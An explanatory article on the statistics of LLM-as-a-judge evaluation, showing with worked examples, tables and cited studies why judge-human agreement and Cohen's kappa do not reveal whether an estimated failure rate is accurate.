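# Why judge–human agreement and kappa do not show whether an estimated failure rate is accurate

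## What a judge-based failure rate is, and what is usually reported with it

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. Developers use one when they have more output than people can read. Expert labelling is slow and expensive, while a judge can grade many thousands of answers at little cost. The practice has spread fast. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the medical literature, found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from January and February 2026 alone.

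Some judges compare two answers and pick the better one. Others grade each answer on its own against a rubric or an answer key, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls "accuracy evaluation". The simplest version returns pass or fail, for example on whether a summary contains an invented fact or a reply gives dangerous advice. A paper or a model's safety documentation then reports the share of outputs marked "fail" as the system's failure rate.

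Developers usually support the failure rate by reporting how well the judge agrees with people. They have people label a sample of the outputs, then report that the judge and the people agreed on, say, 95% of them, or that an agreement statistic called Cohen's kappa was 0.78. These figures measure how well verdicts match on individual outputs, whereas the failure rate is the share of all outputs that fail. A judge can match people on nearly every output and still get the failure rate badly wrong.

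### One judge and 10,000 outputs

Suppose a chatbot has given 10,000 answers, of which 100 are failures according to the human reference labels. The true failure rate π, also called the base rate or prevalence, is then 1%. The judge flags 90 of the 100 failures, meaning it classifies them as failures. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 good answers, which makes 495 false alarms.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
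|---|---|---|---|
| **Human label: failure** | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| **Human label: pass** | 495 false positives (FP) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Failure is the positive class here, as disease is in a medical test, so a "true positive" is a bad answer that the judge marked as a failure. Nearly every quantity that matters for evaluating the judge is a ratio of these counts.

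| Quantity | Computation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (π): true share of outputs that are failures | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Flag rate (q): share of outputs that the judge flags | 585 / 10,000 | 5.85% |
| Sensitivity (Se): share of true failures that the judge flags | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| Specificity (Sp): share of true passes that the judge leaves unflagged | 9,405 / 9,900 | 0.95 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, or precision): share of flags that are true failures | 90 / 585 | 0.154 |
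| Agreement: share of outputs with the same verdict from judge and human | (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 | 94.95% |
| Youden's J: sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 | 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy: (J + 1) / 2 | 1.85 / 2 | 0.925 |

Sensitivity and specificity each use only one row of the two-by-two table, so doubling the number of failures would change neither, as long as the judge handled the new failures as well as the old ones. Agreement combines both rows, so it depends on the mix of passes and failures, and here 99% of the outputs are passes. PPV also depends on this mix, so a judge with reasonably low error rates can still produce mostly false flags, as this one does.

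In practice, developers don't have the whole table, because filling it in would take a human label for all 10,000 answers, which would make the judge unnecessary. They have the bottom row, which comes from the judge, and a validation set of outputs, often a few hundred, that both people and the judge have labelled. They can fill in the inner cells only for that set.

Researchers choose what counts as the human label. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the same judge reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert but 0.51 with the majority of experts. So π is the failure rate by the standards of particular reviewers, and if a report is vague about who they are, readers can't tell exactly which rate is being estimated.

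### Agreement corrected for chance

An agreement of 94.95% sounds impressive until one asks how much of it would have happened anyway. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take that part out:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected if the human and the judge kept their overall flag rates but gave their verdicts independently. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, explains kappa as the excess of observed agreement over chance agreement, divided by the largest value that excess could take. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it can be negative.

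In the example, the human labels mark 1% of outputs as failures and the judge flags 5.85%. If the verdicts were independent, both would be "failure" for 0.01 × 0.0585 of the outputs, or about 0.06%, and both would be "pass" for 0.99 × 0.9415, or about 93.21%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore pe = 0.9327. It accounts for almost all of the observed agreement because both raters pass nearly everything. Observed agreement exceeds pe by only 0.0168 out of a possible 0.0673, so κ = 0.25.

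Few people have an intuition for a kappa of 0.25, so they use a verbal scale. The usual one comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977): below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and 0.81 and above "almost perfect". The example judge is therefore "fair", but this label depends on the base rate as well as the judge, because kappa changes with the base rate even when the judge stays the same.

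Landis and Koch called the divisions between these labels "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one data set, in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. On the same 149 Winnipeg patients, the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 56% and the New Orleans neurologist in 30%. Landis and Koch tested this difference in overall rates separately from agreement on individual patients. Someone who reads "substantial" as a verdict on a failure rate is therefore applying a scale for agreement on individual cases to a question about overall rates.

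### Where the flag rate comes from

The judge in the example flagged 5.85% of outputs. A developer who publishes that figure as the failure rate reports almost six times the true rate, because the figure includes acceptable outputs flagged by mistake as well as real failures.

It may be a real failure that the judge catches. Failures make up a share π of all outputs and the judge flags a share Se of them, which contributes π · Se, or 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. Or it may be a good output that the judge flags by mistake. Good outputs make up 1 − π of the total and the judge flags 1 − Sp of them, which contributes 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The flag rate is the sum:

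q = π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585

The false alarms contribute more than five times as much to the estimated failure rate as the real failures do, because the judge wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and there are 99 good outputs for every bad one.

Collecting the terms in π gives a form that is easier to think with:

q = (1 − Sp) + π · J = 0.05 + 0.85π

This judge's flag rate cannot fall below 5%, so even a flawless chatbot would get a published "failure rate" of 5%. More data would not lower this figure, because it comes from the judge's errors. The flag rate can also be lower than the true failure rate. If half of the outputs were failures, missed failures would outnumber false alarms, and the flag rate would be 47.5%.

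Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that many teams build a judge to score one model and then reuse it to compare models. If a second chatbot fails 2% of the time, twice as often as the first, its flag rate is 6.70% compared with 5.85%, so it looks only about 15% worse. This is the favourable case, in which the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both chatbots. When it doesn't, a difference in flag rates may come from the judge alone.

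*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers the extreme case of a judge that calls every response correct. The judge's sensitivity to failures is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the equation gives a published failure rate of q = 0 whatever the true rate π is. The paper's wider point is that this kind of bias can be corrected by solving the equation for π, given q, Se and Sp. A report that gives a flag rate should therefore also give Se and Sp.

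### What published studies print

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) audits 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators, coding each for the type of verdict and the statistics it reports. By its main coding, 11 of the papers concern graded scores, 7 pairwise comparisons, 3 binary verdicts, 2 panels of several judges and 1 a mix of categorical and graded tasks. Papers on graded scores tend to report several correlation coefficients, while those on binary or pairwise verdicts tend to report accuracy, agreement, win rate, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) or kappa. The 24 papers almost never present their treatment of ties, refusals and invalid outputs as a deliberate choice.

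The three binary papers validate their judges differently. CheckEval has its judge answer yes-or-no checklist questions but validates the aggregated scores by correlation, which does not show the error rates on individual answers. The entry for RAGAS, a tool for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, lists agreement-style figures. ARES, built for the same kind of system, comes closest to providing what is needed for a failure rate. It evaluates the judge as a classifier and uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects estimates from many machine labels with a small set of human labels.

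Three papers are too few to support a percentage, and the audit does not include a count of how many of the 24 print the full two-by-two table. But Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that researchers frequently report agreement statistics without the information needed to interpret them. In their checklist, they ask researchers to report the table, or at least precision and recall. They point out that this requires nothing extra, since anyone who has computed an agreement figure already has the counts.

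In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues examined 134 studies and compared judges with experts on three widely reported measures: agreement, kappa and correlation. In the 13 studies compared on agreement, the values range from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. In the 10 compared on kappa, they range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78 and a mean of 0.76, so the typical kappa is in the "substantial" band. Not all of these are pass-or-fail judgements (the lowest agreement comes from a task with four labels), and some healthcare studies do report sensitivity and specificity, which the review lists among the measures in use. But the review's summary comparison uses agreement, kappa and correlation, which do not separate missed failures from false alarms.

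One study in the review has an agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 for the same data. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to one rating category dominating the others, but the numbers give that explanation only limited support. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement (pe) gives about 0.51, which is roughly what two raters would reach if they had two categories and used both about equally often. A dominant category fits these numbers more easily if the raters had more than two categories. A drop from 0.80 to 0.59 is about what one should expect in ordinary binary data, so such a gap often doesn't mean that failures are rare.

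### Checking which class is positive

Even when a paper reports sensitivity and specificity, readers need to check which class it counts as positive, because this varies between papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses "correct" as the positive class, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* likewise estimates the share of correct responses. Rao and Callison-Burch use MET, the verdict that an output satisfies a rubric criterion. MET is a good result for a criterion such as "cites a source" but a bad one for "contains dangerous advice".

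Sensitivity and specificity swap when "correct" is the positive class, as it is in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The paper's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge labels a correct response as correct, which is specificity when failure is the positive class. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that the judge labels an incorrect response as incorrect, which is sensitivity when failure is the positive class. Neither symbol refers to the flag rate q. The true accuracy θ equals 1 − π, and the share of responses that the judge labels correct equals 1 − q.

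The paper illustrates the bias with a judge whose error rates are 1 − q₁ = 0.1 and 1 − q₀ = 0.3, which the paper would describe as sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. When failure is the positive class, the two values swap, so Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.9. At a true failure rate of 1%, the flag rate is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.6%. Without the swap, the same calculation would give 30.6%.

Agreement and kappa are the same whichever class is treated as positive, so they don't show whether the classes need to be swapped. Precision changes greatly with the choice. For the 10,000 outputs above, it is 15.4% with failure as the positive class and 99.9% (9,405 out of 9,415) with "pass" as the positive class.

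## How high agreement can go with mostly false alarms

The judge in the running example agrees with the human labels on 94.95% of outputs, yet about 85% of its flags are false. This is possible because nearly all of the agreement comes from outputs that the judge didn't flag.

Judge and human agree when the output is a failure and the judge flags it, which happens for a share π · Se of all outputs. They also agree when the output is good and the judge passes it, which happens for a share (1 − π) · Sp. Adding the two gives

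agreement = π · Se + (1 − π) · Sp = 0.009 + 0.9405 = 0.9495

Agreement is therefore a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and specificity has 99% of the weight when the base rate is 1%. Suppose the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.40, and it missed 60 of the 100 failures instead of 10. Agreement would drop by only half a percentage point, to 94.45%. In a validation set of 300 outputs with three failures, the judge's verdict would change on one or two outputs.

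The same problem arises with diagnostic tests. In *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, Eisenberg (1995) plotted a test's accuracy (the share of patients it classifies correctly) against the prevalence of the disease. The plot is a straight line from the test's specificity, when nobody is ill, to its sensitivity, when everybody is. Similarly, a judge's agreement with humans rises as failures get rarer if its specificity is higher than its sensitivity, and falls if it is lower.

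### The share of flags that are real failures

PPV is the part of the flag rate that comes from real failures, divided by the whole flag rate:

PPV = π · Se / (π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)) = 0.009 / 0.0585 = 0.154

In *Diagnostic tests 2*, Altman and Bland (1994) give this formula and apply it to a study of liver scans. Of the patients studied, 75% had an abnormal liver, and 88% of those with abnormal scans did. With the same scan, that 88% would fall to 45% if only 25% of patients had an abnormal liver.

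The table below does the same for the example judge, with sensitivity fixed at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95. The last column is for a judge that passes everything.

| True failure rate (π) | Agreement | PPV | Flag rate (q) | Agreement of a judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 13.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 94.95% | 15.4% | 5.85% | 99% |
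| 0.1% | 95.0% | 1.8% | 5.1% | 99.9% |

Agreement rises slightly from the top row to the bottom, while PPV falls sharply. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, agreement is at its highest, but about 98 of every 100 flags are false. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the judge was improving slightly.

The judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of good outputs, so it is 18 times as likely to flag a failure as a good output. Altman and Bland call this ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), the likelihood ratio. A flag multiplies the odds of failure by 18 at any base rate. When half of the outputs fail, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1. When 1% fail, it raises them only from 1:99 to 18:99, so a flagged output is still probably fine.

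*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests AI systems on legal questions, compared an LLM judge with human raters on answers from GPT-4o and found 88.3% agreement. The paper's table treats "correct" as the positive class, so its "false negatives" are false alarms here. Humans marked 28.0% of the answers as failures, while the judge flagged 37.9%, and 71.5% of its flags were right. The judge's sensitivity was 0.97 and its specificity was 0.85. If it kept those error rates on a system that failed 1% of the time, agreement would fall only to 85.1%, but the share of flags that were right (PPV) would fall to about 6%.

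### A judge that never flags

The last column of the table shows why agreement alone is not enough to validate a judge. At a 1% failure rate, a judge that passes every output agrees with the humans 99% of the time. That is four points higher than the example judge, even though it finds no failures. Eisenberg gives a similar example in which the test does flag cases. With zero sensitivity and 90% specificity, the test still scores close to 90% when the disease is rare, although every positive result is wrong.

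Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. But 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms, and he missed another 23 tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how G. K. Gilbert pointed out in 1884 that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert thought the "serious fallacy" was to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

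Compared with a judge that never flags, each true flag adds one agreement and each false flag removes one. Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms therefore gave him 44 fewer correct forecasts than Gilbert's alternative. A judge's agreement is below 1 − π, where π is the share of failures in the validation set, exactly when more than half of its flags are false. A reader who knows the agreement and π can check whether most flags are false without any other counts.

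The rule applies to two judges in *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Meta. Both judges assessed 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Their accuracies were 0.85 and 0.90, below the 0.917 that a judge would score by never flagging anything. Most of their flags were false, with a precision of 0.32 for the first judge and 0.41 for the second. The first flagged 19.6% of the responses and the second 11.6%.

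Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, reports a small pilot in which an LLM judge graded 54 outputs on several kinds of label and could see the expected behaviour for each item. The judge agreed with Reynolds's own labels on 66.7% to 98.1% of outputs, depending on the kind of label. Most of these figures were at or near what the judge would have scored by always giving the most common label. On safety risk the judge scored below that baseline, and it matched none of the labels on outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky. One person's labels on 54 outputs can't establish how judges behave in general, but the pilot does show that high agreement guarantees little about how well a judge labels the rare class.

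High agreement can also come from a judge that rarely flags anything. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked LLMs to check the grammar benchmark BLiMP. Each item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, and an item is bad if no more than half of the human judges chose the sentence BLiMP labels acceptable. Of the 348 items, 19 (5.5%) were bad, so a checker that accepted every item would agree with the humans about 94.5% of the time.

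When the LLMs had to choose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of items but caught only 9% to 20% of the bad ones. A single human judge agreed with the majority on 86.9% of items and caught 47% of the bad ones, though only 16% of the human's flags were right, compared with 21% to 36% of the LLMs' flags. There were 19 bad items, too few for precise estimates. Still, choosing a checker by agreement would have meant picking an LLM over the human, who caught more than twice as many bad items.

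### How specific the judge has to be

Half of the flags are real when true and false flags are equally common, that is, when π · Se = (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Solving for specificity gives

Sp = 1 − Se · π / (1 − π)

For a higher target PPV, written p, the term after the minus sign is multiplied by (1 − p) / p, which is one-ninth for a PPV of 90%. With sensitivity at 0.90, the requirements are:

| True failure rate (π) | Specificity for a PPV of 50% | Specificity for a PPV of 90% |
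|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 99.90% |
| 0.1% | 99.91% | 99.99% |

When the failure rate drops tenfold, the judge can raise only about a tenth as many false alarms, or fewer, before they outnumber the real failures it catches. At a 1% failure rate, that limit is about 9 good outputs wrongly flagged in every 1,000, and the example judge wrongly flags 50.

Raising the example judge's sensitivity hardly improves its PPV when failures are rare. At a 1% failure rate, catching every failure would raise PPV from 15.4% to 16.8%. Raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 instead would bring PPV to 47.6%. If the aim is flags that people can trust, a developer who improves a judge by showing it more examples of failures may therefore be reducing the wrong kind of error.

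### Screening for rare diseases

Similarly, medical screening applies a cheap test to a large population in which few people have the disease. Altman and Bland warn that many positive results will inevitably be false when doctors screen the general population.

In screening mammography, radiologists' readings usually match whether the woman has cancer, yet most of their alarms are false. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, publishes counts for 2007 to 2013 in *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*. Radiologists flagged 6,367 of 7,323 cancers (a sensitivity of 86.9%) and cleared 1,451,753 of 1,633,101 examinations without cancer (a specificity of 88.9%). Their overall accuracy was 88.9%, whereas clearing every examination would have been 99.6% accurate. The remaining 181,348 examinations without cancer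 were false alarms, so only 3.4% of the flagged examinations were cancers.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. *One or two serological assay testing strategy* (Parry, Easterbrook and Sands, 2017) modelled hepatitis testing for World Health Organization guidelines, using 10,000 hypothetical people and a test with 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity. PPV, the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.92 when 10% of the people were infected, 0.67 at 2% and 0.28 at 0.4%. At 0.4%, the test detected 39 of the 40 infected people and gave 100 false positives. Retesting only the positives with an equally accurate second test left 38 true positives and 1 false positive, which raised PPV to about 0.97.

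That result assumes that the two tests make errors independently. Parry and colleagues caution that kits sold under different names may share components, in which case a person who gets a false positive on one is likely to get a false positive on the other. LLM judges can also share errors. Tang and Qu combined three models from different developers by majority vote, and 29% of the panel's flags on the English benchmark were correct, which is within the range of the individual models. If the models had made errors independently at their measured rates, well over half of the panel's flags would have been correct.

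### Whether false flags matter

WHO still recommended a single test in most settings, even though many positives would be false. Parry and colleagues explain that nobody starts treatment on that result alone, because everyone who tests positive gets further tests. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* similarly notes that how specific a cancer screening test must be depends partly on whether a positive result leads to something minor, such as a skin biopsy, or to abdominal surgery.

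A judge with a low PPV can still be useful when people read every flagged answer before anyone acts on it. In the running example, reviewers who read the 585 flagged answers find 90 failures, whereas they would find about 6 in 585 answers chosen at random. They read 6.5 flagged answers for each failure they find, which rises to about 57 when the failure rate is 0.1%. Because reviewers who read only flagged answers don't see the 10 failures the judge missed, sensitivity matters more than PPV for this use, as long as the reviewers can keep up with the flags.

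If nobody checks the flagged answers, a developer who counts them all as failures will publish the inflated rate of 5.85%, although in other cases misses can offset the false alarms. A developer who uses the same flagged answers as training examples of bad answers will be using a set that is 85% good answers. Training against them would discourage whatever features of good answers trigger the judge.

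Tang and Qu studied a related case, in which a developer deletes flagged items from a benchmark. They filtered 1,693 sentence pairs in Quebec French with an LLM that rated each sentence separately. The LLM agreed with the human majority only 78% of the time. It removed 426 pairs, of which 85 were bad, and left 27 bad pairs in place.

The 341 good pairs the LLM filter removed were not a random selection. Across the French and English benchmarks, language models scored 18.9 points lower on good pairs the filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs therefore removed many of the items that people found clear but models got wrong. All ten models that Tang and Qu tested scored higher on the French benchmark after LLM filtering than after human filtering, by 3.4 points on average.

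## How far the failure rate can be off at a given agreement

A published failure rate can be accurate even when the judge's PPV is low, because the rate depends only on how many outputs the judge flags. Each false alarm raises that count by one and each missed failure lowers it by one, so a judge that makes equal numbers of these errors gets the failure rate exactly right, however many outputs it mislabels.

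Write FP and FN for false alarms and missed failures as shares of all outputs. Then

q − π = FP − FN

1 − agreement = FP + FN

In the running example, false positives (FP) are 4.95% of outputs and false negatives (FN) are 0.10%. Their difference, 4.85 points, is the gap between the flag rate of 5.85% and the true rate of 1%. Their sum, 5.05%, is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human disagree. A reader who knows only the agreement rate can calculate the sum but not the difference, because that rate doesn't show how many disagreements are false positives and how many are false negatives.

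### The largest possible error

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) state in Proposition 2 of *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, at agreement r, the judged rate can differ from the true rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 95% agreement, a failure rate can therefore be up to five percentage points too high or too low. They call this difference the "judge bias" and treat "pass" as the positive class, so their bias has the opposite sign to the error in the failure rate.

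The proof is short. FP and FN are both at least zero, so their difference can't be larger than their sum, which is 1 − r. The error reaches that limit when all the disagreements are of one kind:

- If the judge catches every failure (Se = 1), all disagreements are false alarms, and the flag rate is too high by 1 − r. This takes a specificity of 1 − (1 − r)/(1 − π), which is possible as long as π is no larger than r.
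- If the judge never flags a good output (Sp = 1), all disagreements are missed failures, and the flag rate is too low by 1 − r. This takes a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − r)/π, which is possible as long as π is at least 1 − r.

Suppose 20% of outputs fail and agreement is 95%. A judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.9375 would flag 25% of outputs, and one with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 1 would flag 15%.

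Real judges make both kinds of error, and missed failures can offset false alarms if failures are common, but rare failures can offset only a few. If 1% of outputs fail and agreement is 95%, missed failures account for at most one of the five percentage points of disagreement, and false alarms account for at least four. The flag rate of any such judge is therefore between 4% and 6%, at least four times the true rate. In general, if the failure rate π is less than half of the disagreement 1 − r, the flag rate is too high by at least 1 − r − 2π.

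Some judges also come close to the limit when failures are common. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* disagreed with people on 11.7% of the legal answers and overstated the failure rate by 9.9 points. The more accurate of the two judges in Collot and colleagues' paper disagreed with the labels on about 10% of responses but overstated the violation rate by only 3.3 points, because its misses offset part of its false alarms. A reader could not have predicted either error from the agreement.

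### The range when the flag rate is known

Readers of a published evaluation know the agreement and the flag rate, and want to find which true failure rates are compatible with both.

Take a judge that agrees with people on 95% of outputs and flags 3% of them. Adding and subtracting five points gives a range from −2% to 8%, and the lower end is impossible. A better lower limit comes from the fact that false alarms can't outnumber flags. In 1,000 outputs there are 30 flags and 50 disagreements, which can split like this:

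| False alarms | Correct flags | Missed failures | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 6% |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 2% |

In the first row every flag is correct, so all 50 disagreements are missed failures and the total is 30 + 50 = 80. Each disagreement that turns out to be a false alarm lowers the total by two, because it removes one correct flag and one missed failure. After 30 such steps there are no flags left, and 20 missed failures remain. The true rate is therefore anywhere from 2% to 8%. The general formula for the range, as long as q + (1 − r) is no more than 1, is

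|q − (1 − r)| ≤ π ≤ q + (1 − r)

Requiring the judge to do at least as well as chance rules out the last row, which seems too pessimistic because every flag is wrong, but it only raises the lower limit from 2% to about 2.1%. In the third row, the published rate of 3% is exactly right even though 25 of the 30 flags are false.

The range holds only if the agreement and the flag rate come from the same outputs. In that case the developer has human labels for all of them and can count the failures. The reader has only a six-point range because the developer published the agreement but not the human failure rate for the same sample.

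### Ranking two systems

High agreement doesn't ensure that a judge ranks systems correctly. The ranking would be correct if the judge overstated every system's failure rate by the same amount, but its error can differ between systems. Suppose one chatbot fails 12% of the time and another 4%, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of outputs from each. If all its disagreements on the first chatbot are missed failures, it flags 7% of that chatbot's outputs. If all its disagreements on the second are false alarms, it flags 9%, so the worse chatbot appears to fail less often.

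Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement of r guarantees that models are ranked correctly only when their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten points at 95% agreement. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so without further assumptions a developer would need agreement above 99% on every model compared.

Rare failures make this worse. If two chatbots both fail less often than the judge disagrees with people, agreement can't show which one fails more often. With 95% agreement on each chatbot, the judge could flag only 0.1% of responses from a chatbot that fails 4.9% of the time, but would flag at least 4.9% of responses from one that fails 0.1% of the time.

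Dorner and colleagues tested rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by replacing the answer key with a judge model's answers. The judge, Llama-3 70B, gets 79% of the questions right. They used it to rank the ten models that topped a public leaderboard in July 2024, and the resulting ranking differed a lot from the true one.

They also prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking of models. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge got wrong, where it marks correct answers as errors, so better models get lower scores. This matters most for new models, which are the most likely to be better than the judge.

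A judge with low agreement can still rank models well. In another test, Dorner and colleagues used labels that were correct 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise, and the order of the ten models barely changed. The errors in these labels didn't depend on which model gave the answer. When sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, the gap between two flag rates is J times the gap between the true rates, so a large enough sample gives the right order whenever J is positive.

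Real judges can be less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, Gemma's failure rate was 4.8 points lower than Qwen's, but estimates from two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points higher. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so the results would have appeared clear despite being in the wrong direction. The judges' J was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's.

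On the mathematics questions, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points, but the judges put Qwen ahead by 4.6 and 3.8 points. The paper uses biology as its example of severe failure, so these figures show how large the distortion can get but don't establish how often it happens.

### When the errors cancel

The flag rate is right when false alarms and missed failures are equally common. Subtracting π from the flag-rate equation gives

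q − π = (1 − Sp) − (2 − Se − Sp) · π

For a judge that makes errors of both kinds, this is zero at a single failure rate:

π* = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

The flag rate overestimates the true failure rate when that rate is below π* and underestimates it when it is above. For the judge in the running example, π* is 0.05/0.15, or one third. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same result for accuracy. Its example judge's raw score equals the true accuracy only when 75% of responses are correct, a failure rate of 25%. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 accuracy levels, confidence intervals around that raw score almost never contained the true accuracy at all but a few levels. These intervals account for the limited number of outputs but not for the judge's errors.

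*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of cancellation. In the study, 14 LLMs wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, with rates from 4.6% for Claude Opus 3 to 13.5% for GPT-4.

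The paper treats "valid" as the positive class. With failure as the positive class instead, most of the judges had a specificity above 0.96 and a sensitivity below 0.25. They accepted almost everything, including at least three quarters of the invalid feedback. On the study's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team calls this "rubber-stamping everything".

One might expect such lenient judges to report far too few failures. The table shows what happens with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96, where q = 0.04 + 0.21π:

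| True failure rate (π) | False alarms (FP) | Missed failures (FN) | Flag rate (q) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.96% | 0.75% | 4.2% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 3.80% | 3.75% | 5.05% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 3.20% | 15.00% | 8.2% | 81.8% |

At a true rate of 5%, the flag rate is almost exactly right, although about three in four flags are wrong and the judge misses three in four failures. At 1%, the flag rate is more than four times the true rate, and at 20% it is less than half the true rate. Agreement is highest in the top row, where the flag rate has the largest relative error.

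If the system's failure rate fell from 5% to 1%, the published rate from this judge would fall only from 5.05% to 4.2%, so most of the improvement would be invisible. A developer who checked the judge only when the failure rate was 5% would see a nearly perfect match between the two rates and might wrongly conclude that the judge counts failures well.

Because missed failures and false alarms cancel out in the flag rate, a judge that catches more failures can also give a worse estimate of the failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sensitivity of the 14 judges, 0.535, and the lowest specificity, 0.838. At a failure rate of 7.5%, its flag rate would be 19%, compared with 5.6% for the lenient judge in the table. Gemini would catch more than twice as many failures as the lenient judge, but its estimate of the failure rate would be much less accurate.

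The judges in the study gave widely different failure-rate estimates for individual systems. For Qwen Coder Plus, whose true failure rate was 7.2%, the estimates ranged from 2.4% to 24.8%. Formatting problems may explain part of this spread, since about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or malformed. The average over all the judges was still close to the human rate for the labelled models, because some judges' overestimates offset others' underestimates.

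Jain and colleagues also tried combining the judges by voting. Their best rule rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, and its largest error on the six labelled models was 2.8 points. But the rule caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, with a specificity of 95.5%. With these figures, π* is 6.1%, and five of the six models had failure rates between 4.6% and 7.2%, so cancellation probably explains much of the accuracy. For GPT-4, which had a failure rate of 13.5%, the same figures would give an error of more than five points. The actual error was smaller, so the rule's error rates must have differed on GPT-4's feedback. The team chose the threshold of four using the human labels, and there is little reason to expect it to work as well on a system that fails 1% or 30% of the time.

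Their other method doesn't depend on cancellation. It estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human labels and uses them to work out a new model's failure rate. Its largest error was 15.8 points when it had no labelled models to learn from. With five labelled models, the error on the remaining model averaged 1.2 points. Each of these five-model tests measured the error on a single model, so 1.2 points is a typical error rather than a worst case.

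### Whether 95% agreement is good enough

Developers may reply that no judge is perfect and that 95% agreement is good enough for practical purposes. Whether it is depends on the failure rate. These are the flag rates that 95% agreement allows:

| True failure rate | Lowest possible flag rate | Highest possible flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 4% | 6% |

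Suppose a judge agrees with the human labels on 95% of cases, and those labels are correct. If the true failure rate is 40%, the published rate is between 35% and 45%, so it is off by at most an eighth. A developer deciding whether a system is ready for release would make the same decision at either end of that range. If the true rate is 5%, the published rate can be anything from zero to twice the true rate. If the true rate is 1%, the published rate is between 4% and 6%, at least four times the true rate.

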